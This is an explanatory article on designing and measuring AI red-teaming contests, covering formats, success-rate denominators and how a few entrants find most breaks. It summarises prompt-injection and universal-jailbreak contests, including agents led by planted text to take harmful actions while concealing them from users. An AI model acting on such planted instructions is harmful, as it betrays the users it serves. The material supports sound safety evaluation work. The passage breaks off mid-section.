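# Designing red-teaming contests when a few attackers find most of the breaks

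## What a red-teaming contest is and what it can be used for

Red-teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find the weak points before someone hostile does. Armies and computer-security firms practised it long before anyone tried it on AI. Red-teaming a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, means trying to get the model to do something its developer or operator has forbidden, such as handing over a private record or making an unauthorised payment. A red-teaming contest opens this work to outsiders and pays them for results.

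Red-teaming has no standard method. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions to attackers varied along thirteen dimensions. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises aimed at the same system and the same kind of harm may have almost nothing in common, so readers learn very little from being told only that a model "passed red-teaming".

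### From target behaviour to payment

Suppose an online bookshop sends its subscribers a mystery book each month and has told its chat assistant never to reveal the title in advance. A contest organiser defines a target behaviour, "the assistant reveals the title", and writes down the setting, the tools the assistant can use and the criteria for success. The organiser then puts several developers' models into the assistant's role and shows entrants only their cover names, such as Heron and Otter.

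Organisers of real contests protect this anonymity. In a late-2025 contest on indirect prompt injection (attacks planted in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page), they gave each entrant a different random set of cover names for the models, to keep people from crowding onto the same ones (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a spring 2025 contest on AI agents, let the organisers disqualify anyone who tried to identify the models. Both contests ran on the Arena, the website of Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company.

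An *entrant* is an attacker, which can be a person, a team or, where the rules permit, an automated system. An *attempt* is one try by an entrant against one model on one target behaviour. If Ada, an invented entrant, writes to Heron, reads the reply and sends a reworded message, she has made two attempts. When she thinks Heron has revealed the title, she submits the exchange for judging. In most scenarios of the injection contest, a script checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria. In the spring 2025 contest, entrants could appeal automated verdicts to human experts from the British and American government institutes. If the judges accept Ada's exchange, it is a *break*, and she has broken the *cell* that pairs Heron with "reveals the title". Each cell pairs one model with one target behaviour,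 so two models and five target behaviours make ten cells.

Breaks earn entrants points on a leaderboard. In the spring 2025 contest, an entrant scored only once per cell, no matter how many ways she found to break it, and ties went to the faster entrant. The prize money included awards for leaderboard position, a fixed pot that the organisers divided over all accepted breaks, and a bonus for the first entrant to break one model on every behaviour released in a given wave.

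Suppose Ada's message, with a few words changed, also gets Heron to grant a forbidden discount and to cancel a stranger's order. She then has a *universal attack*, one that works across many behaviours or models with little change. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety restrictions, and a universal jailbreak is a method that does so across a range of forbidden questions. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, considers universal jailbreaks the most likely to enable real-world harm. Someone who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

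The *attack success rate* is breaks divided by attempts, so it depends heavily on what the organiser counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues logged 271,588 attempts; entrants submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and 8,648 passed. The organisers divided by all attempts, which gives 3.2%, but dividing by submissions gives 12.8% for the same people attacking the same models. Anyone comparing rates from two contests should therefore check the denominators first.

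### Three formats

Anyone may enter an open contest with a deadline. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a recent one, which began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and with new scenarios every week until 2 November. The deadline and the ranking draw a crowd and make it work hard for a few weeks. The organiser gives up control over who is in the crowd. (Names are a poor guide to format. Reflection's own *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls this event a "public bug bounty".)

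In a standing bounty, the developer offers a set payment for a specified result, without ranking the attackers and often without a closing date. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a time-limited bounty on biological risks into an ongoing programme that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its preset biosafety challenge. Attackers must apply, and those whom OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. An attacker who works for a month without finding anything is not paid.

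With a paid invited panel, the organiser chooses the attackers and pays them. Gray Swan runs private arenas of roughly this kind for AI laboratories. Participants are vetted and have signed non-disclosure agreements, and the models they attack sometimes lack their usual guardrails. Organisers recruit from public contests, and Gray Swan advertises its weekly practice series, *Proving Ground*, as a way to build the record that gets people hired for such work.

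Contests often combine these formats. For example, Anthropic tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to stop a model from answering dangerous questions. It invited the attackers, as in a panel, but offered a reward only for success, as in a bounty.

### Four aims that pull the design apart

Some organisers care more about finding the single worst break than about finding many weak ones, so it makes sense for them to put the money into one large prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five of its questions, with smaller awards for partial success only at OpenAI's discretion. However, nobody has settled what "worst" means. Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks because developers and governments don't share one.

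*Coverage*, the share of existing weaknesses that a contest finds, calls for nearly the opposite. The organiser wants dull breaks in areas that nobody else tries, and a hundred entrants repeating the best-known trick waste prize money. The list of target behaviours limits what anyone can find, and the wording of the instructions probably matters too. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker fixed, varied only the instructions, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to higher attack success rates than descriptions in between. Success rates also tended to be higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. The attackers were AI models, so we don't know how large these effects would be for human entrants, but the study's conclusion that coverage is something an organiser designs seems right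 for contests as well.

A contest that compares the robustness of models needs fair conditions more than ingenious attacks. Ideally, every model would face the same behaviours for the same length of time from equally skilled attackers, but real contests only approximate this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest late, which may have inflated its attack success rate. In the injection contest, three models could not process images and so faced 29 behaviours instead of 37. Large differences between models can still be meaningful under such uneven conditions. Attack success rates in that contest ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models drew between 130 and 160 different entrants, so a difference in the number of attackers is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold gap,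 although the attackers' skill may have differed between models.

A developer can also use a contest to support a claim that a system is safe, in which case it hopes that nobody finds a break. Anthropic ran a later bounty on an updated version of its classifiers as part of meeting its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a level of protection that its own policy requires for more capable models. A lack of breaks is useful evidence only if strong attackers tried hard, so the organiser needs to record who tried and failed, how long they spent and what experience they had. Even with a good record, people's failure to find breaks does not show that none exist. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that human red-teaming may be nearing saturation as of autumn 2026, especially on Google's Gemini models, but that a more capable automated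 attacker could reliably trick models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. The attacker's goals in that test were harmless actions, so it measured whether a model obeys planted instructions and did not directly measure harm.

A hypothetical contest shows how far the aims can diverge. The bookshop's organiser enters two models, Heron and Otter, sets five target behaviours, and offers one prize to the first entrant who elicits all five from either model with a single method. Most entrants attack only Heron, and Ada wins the prize.

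| Hypothetical result | Heron | Otter |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900 | 100 |
| Attempts by Ada | 100 | 0 |
| Breaks | 45 | 1 |
| Breaks by Ada | 40 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 1% |
| Attack success rate without Ada | 0.6% | 1% |
| Cells broken | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

This contest succeeded as a search for the worst break, because Heron's developer now knows that one method defeats every rule. It is close to worthless as a comparison. Otter looks five times as robust as Heron, but Ada never tried it, and the ranking flips if her attempts are excluded. If all ten cells can be broken, the contest's coverage is only 60% by cell, and four of Otter's five weaknesses are still unknown. Ada's 40 breaks add little because they all rest on one method. Otter's developer would be unwise to advertise the single break as evidence of safety, since it comes from 100 attempts, none of them by the one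 entrant who had shown much skill.

### Why governments and laboratories pay for them

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appear repeatedly in the records of these contests. CAISI, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). According to its own account of its mandate, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

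A contest appeals to such an office because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and fit them to the target, whereas a fixed set of test prompts becomes outdated. This is the main argument in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the Arena's results, Zou makes the same complaint about fixed benchmarks and says that good scores on them give a false sense of security. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but CAISI reaches it too. CAISI also expects the comparison between models to help users decide which ones to trust with a task.

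The institutes get data as well. CAISI helped analyse the injection contest, and the organisers shared the full set of attacks with both governments. UK AISI contributed prize money to the spring 2025 contest and helped calibrate the judging. Gray Swan (2025) announced the US institute as co-judge on 2 April, four days before that contest closed. The contest was also used for recruiting, as the ten entrants with the most breaks could have a fast-tracked job interview at UK AISI or Gray Swan.

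Laboratories receive the attacks on their own models, and the spring 2025 contest included several models before their release, when a fix is presumably easiest. Laboratories also have more to lose now that models can act as agents, because an agent that reads email and spends money can do damage that a chatbot can't. The political risk has also grown. In 2026 a single jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned with a new classifier in Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

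### When a few entrants find most of the breaks

A contest's results depend on who takes part as well as on the model, though all of these uses treat them as a measure of the model. Anthropic's prototype classifiers faced 183 invited participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying for a reward of up to $15,000. The trade publication MediaPost reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public, and 339 people took part. HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that four teams earned a total of $55,000 and that one of them had a universal jailbreak. The tasks differed (ten questions in the first test, eight levels in the second), so the change in participants can't fully explain the different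 results. But without that one team, the public challenge would have produced no clear universal jailbreak either, even with nearly twice as many participants.

The injection contest had the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical universal attacks, and four of these groups each came from just one of the 464 entrants. The largest group worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours and on nine models. Someone else might have found it eventually, but the organisers could not count on that.

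What the organiser pays for also affects which breaks get reported. Under a bounty for universal jailbreaks, an attacker who finds a narrow break can hope only for a discretionary award and may not bother to write it up. Effort is even harder to observe. Anthropic's 3,000 hours come to about 16 per participant, but the average would be the same whether everyone worked two days or a dozen people did nearly all the work.

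An organiser also can't assume that the best attackers will keep coming. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people both able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk as the work has become more technical, although the Arena's online community still numbers about 15,000. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If someone like that skips a contest, pursues a different prize or gives up after an evening, the breaks they would have found stay unfound, which makes the model's attack success rate look better.

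## How concentrated breaks are and how to measure it

The best published figures on concentration come from the indirect prompt injection contest. The top 50 of its 464 entrants made about 88% of the attempts and about the same share of the breaks. Other contests were also concentrated, but their organisers counted different things, so their percentages have to be converted before they can be compared.

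### Fifty entrants out of 464

The injection contest ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. A pilot wave had four target behaviours, which the organisers left out of the main results, and two further waves had 37. The agent used tools such as an email account or a shop's ordering system in 18 of the 41 behaviours, worked as a coding assistant in 15, and operated a screen with mouse and keyboard in eight. To count as a break, the planted text usually had to make the agent take the harmful action without revealing this to the user in its final reply.

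Entrants had an easier job than a real attacker would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text went in, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest break rate (0.5%), and about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest (8.5%). That is about 60 breaks for Opus and nearly 1,700 for Gemini, so Gemini accounted for almost a fifth of all breaks across the 13 models.

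The gap looks different when we count the behaviours on which each model was broken. Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 behaviours and DeepSeek V3.1, which can't process images, on all 29 that it faced. They broke Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37. For other models, we can calculate a minimum from a benchmark that the organisers built afterwards. They kept at most nine breaks per behaviour for each model, so the 315 they kept for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier must come from at least 35 of the 41 behaviours (the benchmark includes the pilot wave). The same calculation gives at least 21 behaviours for Grok 4, 19 for GPT-5, 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The minimum is less informative for models with few breaks. For Opus 4.5 it is only five, compared with the 13 counted above.

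On average, each of the top 50 made nearly 4,800 attempts, or almost 230 a day, while each of the other 414 made about 79 in the whole contest. The top 50 averaged 152 breaks each, compared with 2.5 for the others.

Even where the percentages match, the 50 busiest entrants may not all be among the 50 with the most breaks. The organisers removed as duplicates only identical texts sent to the same model for the same behaviour, so an entrant who changed one word and succeeded again added another break to the total. Some of those 152 breaks are probably near-copies.

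Concentration also affects how to read the contest's other results. Dziemian (2026) stresses in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, his summary for Gray Swan, that models kept breaking at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of a plateau. When 50 people make most of the attempts, that rate largely reflects how those 50 worked, and it might have fallen if a dozen of them had lost interest. Results for a single model are even more fragile. The 60 or so breaks of Opus 4.5 could easily have come from a handful of people, and the overall figure of 88% would not show this.

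### Earlier crowds

Anthropic saw the same pattern in 2022, with paid workers and no prizes. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how the company hired 324 crowdworkers to try to get its models to behave badly in conversation. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Each conversation counted as an attack whether or not it worked, so the 80% is a share of attempts. Anthropic paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and some reused a template with small changes to get through more.

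A matching figure for breaks would be hard to produce from this study, because people often disagreed about which attacks had worked. The workers rated their own success, and three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations. Ganguli and colleagues call the agreement among raters "poor to fair". Measuring how concentrated breaks are requires a judge whose verdicts other people would mostly agree with.

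The capture-the-flag contest at SaTML 2024, an academic conference on secure machine learning, had a clearer criterion, because entrants won by extracting a hidden string. Teams first wrote defences to stop a chatbot from revealing the string, then attacked each other's defences. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 163 teams registered, 65 attacked and 35 broke at least one defence. Together, those 35 broke all 44 defences. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the overall success rate of 4% is little guide to current systems. The dataset is more useful today. It contains all 137,063 chats, labelled with the attacking team, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each team contributed.

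Success was spread far more evenly in a ten-day contest that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that about 56% of the 504 registrants solved none of the 11 challenges. The 217 who solved at least one solved a median of ten, and 72 solved all 11. Those 72 account for about 45% of the 1,772 solves. Their share could hardly be much larger, because each participant could record at most 11 solves.

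### Later contests of 2026

Little entrant-level data is available from the contests held since. The most informative of these is Security Arena, which ran in March and April 2026. Entrants submitted attack programs, and the organisers ran them against defences that other entrants had built around the same open-weight model. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, report 21 submitted attackers plus a baseline of their own. The attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 scored battles, or about 20%, and the gap between the best and worst attackers' win rates was 23.3 percentage points. Because the organisers ran the battles, entrants could not accumulate wins simply by playing for longer.

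Some contests publish a leaderboard but not the number of successful attacks by each team. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), on attacks against models for autonomous driving, lists first-phase scores from 56.81 for first place to 38.38 for twentieth. Readers can use these scores to compare how well teams did on a common task, but not to work out what share of the successful attacks each team found. The list also leaves out the weaker teams, those ranked below twentieth.

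The autumn 2026 contest that Kahn described would be the obvious source of new evidence, but Gray Swan does not seem to have published results by early December.

### Top share and the cumulative curve

The *top share* is the simplest measure of concentration. It is the fraction of all breaks that came from the entrants who found the most, whether that means the top 50, the top tenth or just the top one. In the invented bookshop contest, Ada found 40 of the 46 breaks, so the top share for a single entrant was 87%.

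The top attackers' share should be reported with the total number of participants. In the injection contest, the top 50 were 11% of entrants and accounted for 88% of attempts and breaks. Among Anthropic's workers in 2022, the top 50 were 15% of the group and accounted for 80% of attempts. Some of the difference between 88% and 80% would remain after adjusting for group size, since the smaller fraction held the larger share, but only the 88% figure includes breaks.

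A *cumulative curve* shows the top share for every cut-off. The horizontal axis gives the number of entrants, starting with the most productive, and the vertical axis gives the share of breaks they found together. If every entrant found the same number of breaks, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more concentrated the contest, the more steeply the curve rises at the left before flattening.

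The whole curve is worth publishing because very different contests can look the same at a single point. If the top 50 entrants hold 88% of the breaks, they might hold 1.76% each, and losing one of them would make little difference. Or one person might hold 40% and the other 49 share 48%, in which case the contest would lose two-fifths of its breaks if that person dropped out.

Organisers should draw one curve for attempts, with entrants ranked by attempts, and another for breaks, with entrants ranked by breaks. It also helps to count the breaks found by the entrants who made the most attempts, since this shows whether they were the ones who succeeded.

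### The effective number of contributors

The *effective number of contributors* condenses the whole curve into one figure. Take each entrant's share of the breaks, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first entrant's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. If ten people contribute equally, each share is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the effective number is 10. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

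Suppose that six other entrants in the bookshop contest found the remaining six breaks, one each. Seven people succeeded, but the effective number is 1.3, which seems right because Ada found nearly all the breaks.

The published share for the injection contest is enough to set an upper bound on the effective number of contributors. If the top 50 split their 88% equally, each has a share of 0.0176, and the squares of those shares add up to 0.01549. If the other 414 split their 12% equally, their squared shares add only 0.00003. One divided by the total is about 64, so the contest, with 464 entrants, was at least as concentrated as one with about 64 equal contributors.

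This figure is an upper bound because equal shares within a group give the smallest possible sum of squares, and real shares are never equal. The true figure could be much lower with the same top-50 share. If one entrant held 20% of the breaks and the other 49 split 68% equally, the effective number would be about 20. If one entrant held 40% and the other 49 split 48% equally, it would be about 6.

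We can also calculate the effective number from the mean and standard deviation of the entrants' counts. If the standard deviation is c times the mean, the effective number for n entrants is n / (1 + c²). This gives a lower bound for Security Arena, assuming that each of the 22 attackers fought equally many battles. Their success rates averaged about 20% and lay within a band 23.3 points wide, so the standard deviation is at most half that width, or 11.65 points. Then c is at most 0.6, and the effective number is at least 16 out of 22.

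The table applies these calculations to the contests with enough published data. The last column is derived from the counts that the organisers reported.

| Source | What is counted | Size of the field | Published concentration | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Breaks | 464 entrants | Top 50 hold about 88% | At most 64 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Attempts | 324 workers | Top 50 hold about 80% | At most 77 |
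| Debenedetti and colleagues | Successful chats | 65 attacking teams | 35 teams hold all of them | At most 35 |
| Bozdemir and colleagues | Challenges solved | 217 with a solve | Top 72 hold about 45% | 178 to 194 |
| Jain and colleagues | Battles won | 22 attack programs | Rates span 23.3 points | At least 16, if all fought equally often |

The HackerOne contest looks almost perfectly equal, and its scoring unit explains much of this. A cap on each entrant's score sets a minimum for the effective number, since no share can exceed the cap divided by the total. The spring 2025 contest on AI agents also had a cap, though a far higher one. Gray Swan (2025) reports 22 models and 44 behaviours, and an entrant could score only once for each pair of model and behaviour, so nobody could score more than 968 times. If the 62,000 breaks that Gray Swan reports follow the same rule, no entrant held more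 than 1.6% of them, and the effective number was at least 64. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports nearly 2,000 participants, so the breaks could still have been highly concentrated.

The choice of what to count can therefore matter as much as who entered. The SaTML teams had 5,461 successful chats, but these covered only 610 pairings of an attacking team with a defence it broke, or about nine chats per pairing. A team that kept extracting the same secret would look dominant in a count of chats but ordinary in a count of pairings.

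An organiser who cares about coverage should run the calculation on cells as well as on breaks. In the bookshop contest, the person who found the only break on Otter has just 2% of the breaks, but nobody else broke that cell, which is one of only six broken. The same problem arises with real models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks from the injection contest, the 44 sampled breaks of Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the breaks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. A plain count gives both kinds of break the same weight, which undervalues the people who broke the hardest target.

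### Estimating concentration from a power law

Before a contest, an organiser has no counts and may want to guess the top share from past experience. The usual shortcut is to assume that breaks per entrant follow a power law, a kind of heavy-tailed distribution. In a pure power law, the fraction of entrants with more than x breaks is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the *tail exponent*. The smaller a is, the larger the share of breaks the top entrants find.

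The top share follows in two steps. Line up the entrants from most breaks to fewest. Someone who stands a fraction q of the way down the line has a number of breaks proportional to q^(−1/a). Adding up from the front of the line to a fraction p, and dividing by the sum for the whole line, gives

share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

The formula holds only when a is greater than 1. Otherwise, the distribution has no finite average, and the total in the denominator is infinite.

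Research on bug bounties for ordinary software gives an exponent a of 1.63. With that exponent, the top tenth of entrants makes 0.1^(1 − 1/a) = 0.1^0.387, or about 41%, of the finds. This share changes a lot with the exponent. It is 32% for an exponent of 2, 59% for 1.3, and 88% for 1.06.

For the injection contest, the bug-bounty exponent predicts that the top 50 hold about 42%, less than half the actual 88%. An exponent of 1.06 reproduces the 88%, but it also gives the single busiest entrant about 70% of all attempts. That is some 190,000 attempts in three weeks, or more than six a minute, day and night. Entrants have limited time, so the distribution must depart from a pure power law before it reaches the top.

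The exponent can also be unreliable in small contests. It describes the tail, which may be only a couple of dozen people in a contest with a few hundred entrants, so one person's absence can noticeably change the estimate. Some contests have no such tail. In the HackerOne contest, the median successful entrant solved ten of 11 challenges, so a power law would be the wrong shape.

Another risk is confusing two conventions for the exponent. Some authors report the tail exponent a, and others report the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one. A tail exponent of 1.63 and a density exponent of 2.63 therefore describe the same data. Using 2.63 in the formula by mistake would predict that the top tenth holds 24%, when the correct figure is 41%.

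The formula is therefore acceptable for a rough budget but a poor way to report results. Once a contest is over, the organiser has the actual counts and no reason to replace them with a fitted curve.

### Who counts as an entrant

Most measures of concentration also depend on which teams are counted. At SaTML, the 35 successful teams were 21% of those that registered and 54% of those that attacked. The lower figure makes the task look much harder because the 163 registered teams included some that came only to write defences and never tried to attack.

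In the HackerOne contest, the top tenth's share of solves depends on whether registrants who solved nothing are counted. The top tenth of all 504 registrants is 50 people, who solved everything and account for 31% of the solves. The top tenth of the 217 registrants with at least one solve is about 22 people, who account for 14%.

"Active" is the hardest of these categories to define. Bozdemir and colleagues apply it only to entrants who solved something, so a person who tried for ten days and failed counts as inactive, as does one who signed up and never tried. Debenedetti and colleagues count any team that attacked. In a bounty on a newer version of its classifiers, Anthropic included queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the access for something else. This filter is sensible, but it could in principle also exclude a very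 skilled attacker whose queries the classifier rarely caught.

Community size is an even less direct measure of participation. Kahn notes that the 15,000 people cited for Gray Swan's Arena are participants in its Discord channel. In the injection contest on the same platform, 464 people made at least one attempt. Dziemian and colleagues don't report how many of them found at least one break. If, hypothetically, 150 did, the top 50 would be a third of the successful entrants, and their 88% would look somewhat less extreme.

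Registrants are the right group for predicting turnout, because an organiser who needs 200 participants has to know how many sign-ups that requires. For judging how hard the task was, the right group is the people who made an attempt. The effective number is the same for registrants, active entrants and successful ones, because an entrant with no breaks has a share of zero and adds nothing to the sum of squares. This makes it the safest of these measures for comparing contests. However, it does not measure failed effort, so an organiser who reports it should also report how many people tried and found nothing.

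## Whether the skew comes from skill, effort, luck or the rules

An organiser who wants more breaks, or less dependence on a handful of people, needs to know why those people are ahead. If they work longer, paying ordinary entrants for more hours should do nearly as well. If they are more skilled, persuading a few of them to return may help more than recruiting many new entrants. If they were lucky, the organiser needs to run each attack several times before counting it. If the scoring rewards repeated submissions of the same trick, changing the rules would remove some of the skew without any new entrants.

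### The busiest entrants had an average success rate

In the indirect prompt injection contest, the top 50 entrants accounted for about 88% of attempts and about 88% of breaks. If the same 50 people led on both measures, they succeeded on about 3.2% of their attempts (an average of 152 breaks from about 4,780 attempts each), and so did the other 414 entrants (2.5 breaks from about 79 attempts each). Dziemian and colleagues report the same 88% share for submissions, so on the same assumption, both groups submitted their work for judging equally often, about once in four attempts.

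If effort explains the skew, a top entrant found 60 times as many breaks by making 60 times as many attempts, and 60 ordinary entrants could replace them. The organisers instead attribute the skew to "a small number of skilled participants", but the equal percentages do not show that skill was the cause.

The percentages don't rule it out either, because the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the 50 with the most breaks. No group of 50 found more than 88% of the breaks, so the 50 busiest entrants succeeded on at most about 3.2% of their attempts. Making more attempts did not go with a higher success rate. The 50 with the most breaks, however, succeeded on at least 3.2% of theirs, and possibly far more. If they made only 70% of the attempts, for example, their success rate was 4.0%, against 1.3% for everyone else.

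Rounding also matters because the attackers outside the top 50 account for such a small share of the totals. If the top 50 made 86% of the attempts and found 90% of the breaks, they would have succeeded 3.3% of the time and the rest 2.3%.

Entrants also chose their own targets, which differed in difficulty. Success rates were 4.8% where the agent used tools such as email, 3.1% where it operated a screen and 2.5% where it wrote code. An entrant's success rate can fall even as they improve, if they break the easy targets first and then move on to harder ones.

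Effort may result from skill. Someone who finds a break in the first hour has good reason to spend the next three weeks on the contest, while someone who finds nothing will probably leave. If that happened, paying the unsuccessful participants to stay would not have produced another 152 breaks each.

Finally, the number of attempts is a crude measure of effort. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft interviews one of the top scorers of the spring 2025 contest on AI agents, who competes as Clovis Mint. Mint spent several hours rewording one approach against a Claude model, abandoned it, started again with small harmless tests and found a break within ten minutes. Those hours appear in the attempt counts as a long run of failures by one of the best attackers in the field.

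### Evidence for skill

The universal attacks are the best evidence for skill in the injection contest, since four of the five groups each had a single author. Those four people wrote 98 of the 117 breaks in the groups, and nine people contributed the other 19. The largest attack carried over to 21 behaviours, which is hard to explain by one lucky reply.

However, the organisers grouped attacks by wording, so two entrants who had the same idea but worded it differently would be in separate groups. This makes each group more likely to have a single author. The number of attempts could also explain the result. If discoveries were proportional to attempts, three or four of the four authors would come from the top 50 even if all entrants were equally skilled. Dziemian and colleagues don't report how many attempts those four made. A universal attack from someone with only a hundred attempts would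 be much stronger evidence of skill.

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared novices, who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower out of 10, with experts, who rated theirs at 6 or higher. Each group made up half of the 92 participants. Everyone worked alone to get GPT-3.5 to write a detailed fake news story, and each received a $15 gift card. The experts' best results more often reached the top scores, and their total scores were higher. Some novices failed on every attempt.

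Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, so persistence may explain part of the gap. They could also stop at any time. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for the gap, and GPT-3.5 was a far easier target than current models.

Their notes on what people did are more informative. Of the 46 novices, 39 tried entering the forbidden request unchanged, which never worked. Only 11 of the 46 experts did. Most experts borrowed from existing jailbreaks, while the novices' attempts were more varied, and one approach that novices came up with worked at least once for everybody who used it. Much of the experts' advantage may therefore have been knowledge that a novice could pick up by reading, which would help an organiser who can't find enough experts.

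The number of contests someone has entered is a poor measure of their skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers a security contest rather than an attack on AI models. Among participants who reported expertise in neither AI nor security contests, 85% completed at most one challenge. But eight of the ten highest scorers had entered two or fewer contests before.

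Screening also affects how much of the skew comes from skill. When Anthropic recruited for the test of its prototype classifiers, it had Claude 3 Opus grade applicants on skill, effort and ethics, and it admitted the high scorers. Differences in results among entrants chosen this way will owe more to hours worked, even if skill matters enormously in the wider population.

### How much luck can explain

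Luck in individual attempts is far too small to produce the skew. If all 464 entrants in the injection contest had made the same number of attempts, each with a 3.2% chance of success, they would have averaged about 19 breaks each. The luckiest 50 would have found about 15% of all breaks, whereas the actual top 50 found 88%.

Luck in finding a method could matter much more. Dziemian and colleagues link sharp rises in breaks of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of templates that worked widely. Anyone who stumbles on such a template can reuse it on many cells, and their count of breaks will look like a brilliant attacker's.

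Early luck may also determine who stays in the contest. If each attempt has a 3.2% chance of success, about one in five equally able entrants would find nothing in their first 50 attempts.

The judging also adds luck, because a language model can answer the same text differently each time and the organisers judged each attack on a single reply. When they reran the benchmark's breaks on the models where they had first worked, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works one time in ten can therefore earn the same credit as one that nearly always works. Ten slight variants of the weaker attack would give a 65% chance of at least one break, so a persistent entrant can score well with unreliable attacks.

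Dziemian and colleagues say that the volume of the contest made it impractical to test every attack more than once, though they would like to in future. Rerunning only the 8,648 breaks, five times each, would take about 43,000 runs, roughly a sixth of the attempts the contest had already handled. This would show which breaks are reliable, but would miss the failed attacks that would have worked on a second try.

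### How the rules shape the counts

A rule that pays for each break rewards entrants for repeating whatever worked last time. Dziemian and colleagues note that some entrants may have used a single strategy in many attempts. They saw no clearly right way to merge these attempts, so they left them in the data. The same incentive helps explain why Anthropic's crowdworkers reused templates in 2022.

The spring 2025 contest prevented this by allowing only one score per cell, but the number of breaks then hardly separated the best attackers, and speed decided their final order. Clovis Mint tied for first with 924 of a possible 968 breaks and placed fourth on speed, so at least four people had the same total. Croft also quotes Wyatt Walls, another successful entrant, who called the contest a race and said that the prompts were not best practice.

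In the HackerOne contest, the limit of 11 solves also kept participants from raising their scores through repetition. Bozdemir and colleagues describe the results as a "bimodal" distribution of skill, but the many low scores may be due as much to lack of effort as to lack of skill. The limit hides any differences among the top scorers.

An organiser can check part of the rules' effect by recounting the same breaks by cell or by attack family and seeing how far the concentration falls. But entrants chose how to spend their time under the original rules, so a recount can't show what they would have done under different ones. The only way to learn that is to run the contest under both sets of rules, ideally with entrants assigned at random.

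### A model with attackers and targets

Exam boards face a similar problem, since a pupil's mark depends on both the pupil and the difficulty of the paper. A common solution is the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies it to AI models that answer test prompts. In a contest, the attackers take the place of the pupils, and the cells take the place of the questions:

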